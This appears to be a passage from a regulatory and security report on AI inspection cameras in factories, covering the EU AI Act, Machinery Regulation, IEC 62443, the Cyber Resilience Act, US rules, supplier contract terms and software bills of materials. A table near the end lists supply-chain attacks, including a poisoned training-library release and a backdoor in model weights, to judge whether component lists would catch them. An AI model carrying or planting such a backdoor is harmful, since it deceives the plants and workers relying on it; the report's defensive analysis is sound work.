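Under the AI Act, a model built into a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product is covered by certain EU laws and needs an assessment by an outside body. Under the Digital Omnibus, published as EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI used solely for quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still is.

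| What the model does | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Rejects scratched housings | No |
| Stops the reject arm when it sees a hand | Yes, if the law requires an outside assessment |
| Finds cracks in brake parts | Unclear |
| Rates how fast each worker packs parts | Yes, because evaluating workers is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses |

It is unclear whether the brake-inspection model is exempt. A missed crack could kill a driver, so the exception for quality control may not apply. But the model is a component of an inspection machine, not of the car, and machinery law mainly protects people near the machine. A supplier of such a model should get legal advice before assuming that it is exempt.

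The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main system. The AI Act still determines which models in machines are high-risk, but the detailed requirements will come from additions to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) calls that regulation the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The Commission must write the additions in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028.

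This move leaves a gap in the rules on model suppliers. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model, setting out the information and technical access that the supplier will give. This requirement does not apply directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission does not have to carry it over. An integrator that wants such an agreement for a hand detector will have to negotiate it.

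### IEC 62443 and what a certificate shows

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

| Part | Who uses it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 4-1 | Makers of devices and software | Secure development, including protection of signing keys, checks on bought-in components and delivery of updates |
| 4-2 | Makers of individual products | Technical functions such as logins, update checks and secure start-up |
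| 2-3 | Makers and plants | Patch management |
| 2-4 | Integrators and maintenance firms | Secure installation and servicing |

Part 4-2 has four security levels, from protection against accidental misuse at level 1 to protection against skilled, well-funded attackers at level 4. Cameras at every level must be able to receive updates, but only those at level 2 or above must check that the updates are authentic. A buyer who asks for "a camera certified to IEC 62443" without naming a level could get one that accepts forged firmware.

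Part 2-3 describes how makers and plants can share the work of patching. The plant keeps an inventory of its devices and their versions. The maker announces which patches exist and which it has tested with its products, preferably in a standard file format that the plant's software can read. The plant then tests, schedules and installs each patch and records the result. Part 2-3 is a technical report, so its recommendations are not binding.

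A certificate for part 4-1 shows that an assessor examined the maker's development process and found evidence that staff follow it. A certificate for part 4-2 shows that a particular product version had the required functions. Neither certificate shows that an AI model can detect scratches or is free of backdoors, and a certified supplier can still be hacked. Buyers should check which version, development site and security level the certificate covers, and when it expires.

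Certification is still useful, because a supplier that protects its keys and has a working process for fixing flaws is less likely to be compromised and should recover faster. But certification does not replace the declaration of conformity that the CRA will require. The CRA will let manufacturers assess most ordinary products themselves, and inspection cameras are not on its list of products that need stricter assessment.

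### What US law requires

No general US law requires a private factory to check signatures, test models or isolate its cameras. CISA and its partners only "encourage" owners to follow their guidance on AI in OT, and CISA's patching deadlines apply only to federal agencies.

Some factories have duties because of what they make or who buys it. Makers of medical devices must validate the software they use in production. Defence contractors that handle sensitive government information must meet the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules, which it began phasing into contracts in November 2025. At the middle level of these rules, assessors check that a contractor has documented its OT but do not test the equipment against the other requirements. Federal contractors may also face restrictions on equipment from certain Chinese companies.

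A 2022 law directs CISA to make companies in critical infrastructure, including some manufacturers, report serious incidents within 72 hours, but the duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect. Listed companies must disclose incidents that matter to investors. Since 2020, California has required makers of internet-capable devices sold there to include reasonable security features. None of these rules gives a factory a right to five years of security updates. An American plant can benefit from the CRA if a camera maker sells the same product, with the same support, in the EU and the US.

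### Terms to ask suppliers for

The joint guidance from CISA and its partners lists what plants should demand from suppliers of equipment with built-in AI. For the inspection cameras, the contract could turn that list into these terms:

| Recommended term | Possible wording for the cameras |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI features | The supplier lists every function that uses a model and every outside connection it makes |
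| Component list | The supplier provides a software bill of materials with each release and states where it hosts its models |
| Warnings about the AI | The supplier reports signs that the model gives wrong answers, as well as software flaws |
| Control of data | The supplier trains on the plant's pictures only with written permission |
| Operation without constant internet access | A disconnected camera keeps inspecting for at least 90 days |
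| Right to disable AI features | The plant can switch off the model and use fixed rules instead |

The plant should add to the contract a support end date, the name of the company that signs the converted model, and a deadline for telling the plant about a break-in. It also needs a remedy, such as the right to return the cameras or withhold payment, because a promise without one is difficult to enforce.

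A small plant may struggle to get these terms from a large camera maker. Its best chance is before the purchase, when it can compare offers and reject a supplier that refuses to answer. If every supplier refuses to disclose its components, the plant can choose a camera that works without an internet connection and give it fewer permissions. A specialist can also identify many components by analysing the firmware if the maker has not encrypted it.

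### Would a component list have exposed these attacks?

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software and their versions. The CRA will require manufacturers to draw up an SBOM covering at least the top-level components, meaning those the product uses directly. They must show it to the authorities on request but do not have to give it to customers.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also recommends, where possible, a model bill of materials that records a model's origin and version. For the scratch detector, a useful one would list the version and hash of the base model, the training pictures, the training library and the conversion tool.

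| Case | Would an accurate list have exposed it in advance? | Would it have helped afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned Ultralytics release | No; the list would have named an official version | Yes, by identifying models trained with it |
| Altered compression code | Only if someone compared its hash with a clean copy | Yes, once researchers had identified the bad version |
| Backdoor in the weights | No; the list would have contained the backdoored file's own hash | Yes, by finding other cameras with the same file |
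| Implants in Ledger wallets | No; attackers added the parts after manufacture | Hardly |
| CloudSail in the Unitree robot | Probably, if it had included the remote-access service | Yes |
| Flaws in llama.cpp and ExecuTorch | No, until someone had found the flaws | Yes, by showing which devices needed the fix |

An ordinary component list would therefore have exposed none of the attacks in advance. CloudSail is the strongest example in favor of such lists, but it was not a proven attack. An intruder who controls the build server can also falsify the list, and the supplier will then sign it along with the malicious file.

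Component lists are more useful for cleaning up after a compromise. Suppose the plant trained 40 models in a year, two of them with Ultralytics 8.3.41. An engineer with accurate lists could find those two in minutes instead of having to investigate or retrain all 40. This is a good reason to ask for the lists, but a complete list is not evidence that a model is safe.

### Who pays for secure updates

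When the European Commission proposed the CRA in 2022, it estimated that compliance would cost up to €29 billion, or about 2% of the market's €1,485 billion turnover. It expected the law to reduce the cost of security incidents by €180 billion to €290 billion a year. These were forecasts by the institution proposing the law, and the saving is much harder to estimate than the cost.

Supporters argue that suppliers should pay because only they can fix their products. A camera maker can repair a flaw once, whereas a thousand customers would each have to work around it. Without a legal minimum, a maker that pays for ten years of updates also risks losing sales to a cheaper competitor that provides none.

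The main objection is that much of the cost is the same however many cameras a company sells. If documentation, testing and reporting cost €50,000 a year for one product, a maker that sells 5,000 cameras a year pays €10 per camera, and one that sells 100 pays €500. A German press release, *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) verschlanken / Mittelständische Unternehmen entlasten* (2026), calls for a slimmer law to relieve medium-sized companies. CircleID's *Unfolding Forensics of a Lawfare Train Wreck* argues that the CRA's obligations are so broad that the law may be less effective and harder to enforce. If small specialists leave the market, plants will depend more on a few large suppliers, and a compromise at one of them could affect more factories.

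The law does not fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline, although they still have to report. The Commission's July guidance also made it less likely that a routine security fix would trigger disproportionate paperwork, according to *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) by the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group. A maker that had to repeat its whole assessment after every fix would have a reason to release fewer fixes.

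The final CRA does not treat volunteer open-source developers as manufacturers merely because a company uses their work. Developers had feared that they would become liable for code they give away. A manufacturer such as Siemens must check the Debian components in a computer it sells, report any flaws it finds to their maintainers and, where appropriate, share its fixes. Organisations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use, known as stewards, have lighter duties. They must report exploited flaws and severe incidents to the extent that they are involved in development, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), but the CRA exempts them from fines.

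Volunteers may still have extra work if hundreds of manufacturers send them security questionnaires, and the CRA does not require manufacturers to pay for the answers. A company that earns money from its own open-source software, as Ultralytics does by selling commercial licences, is more likely to count as a manufacturer and have all of a manufacturer's duties.
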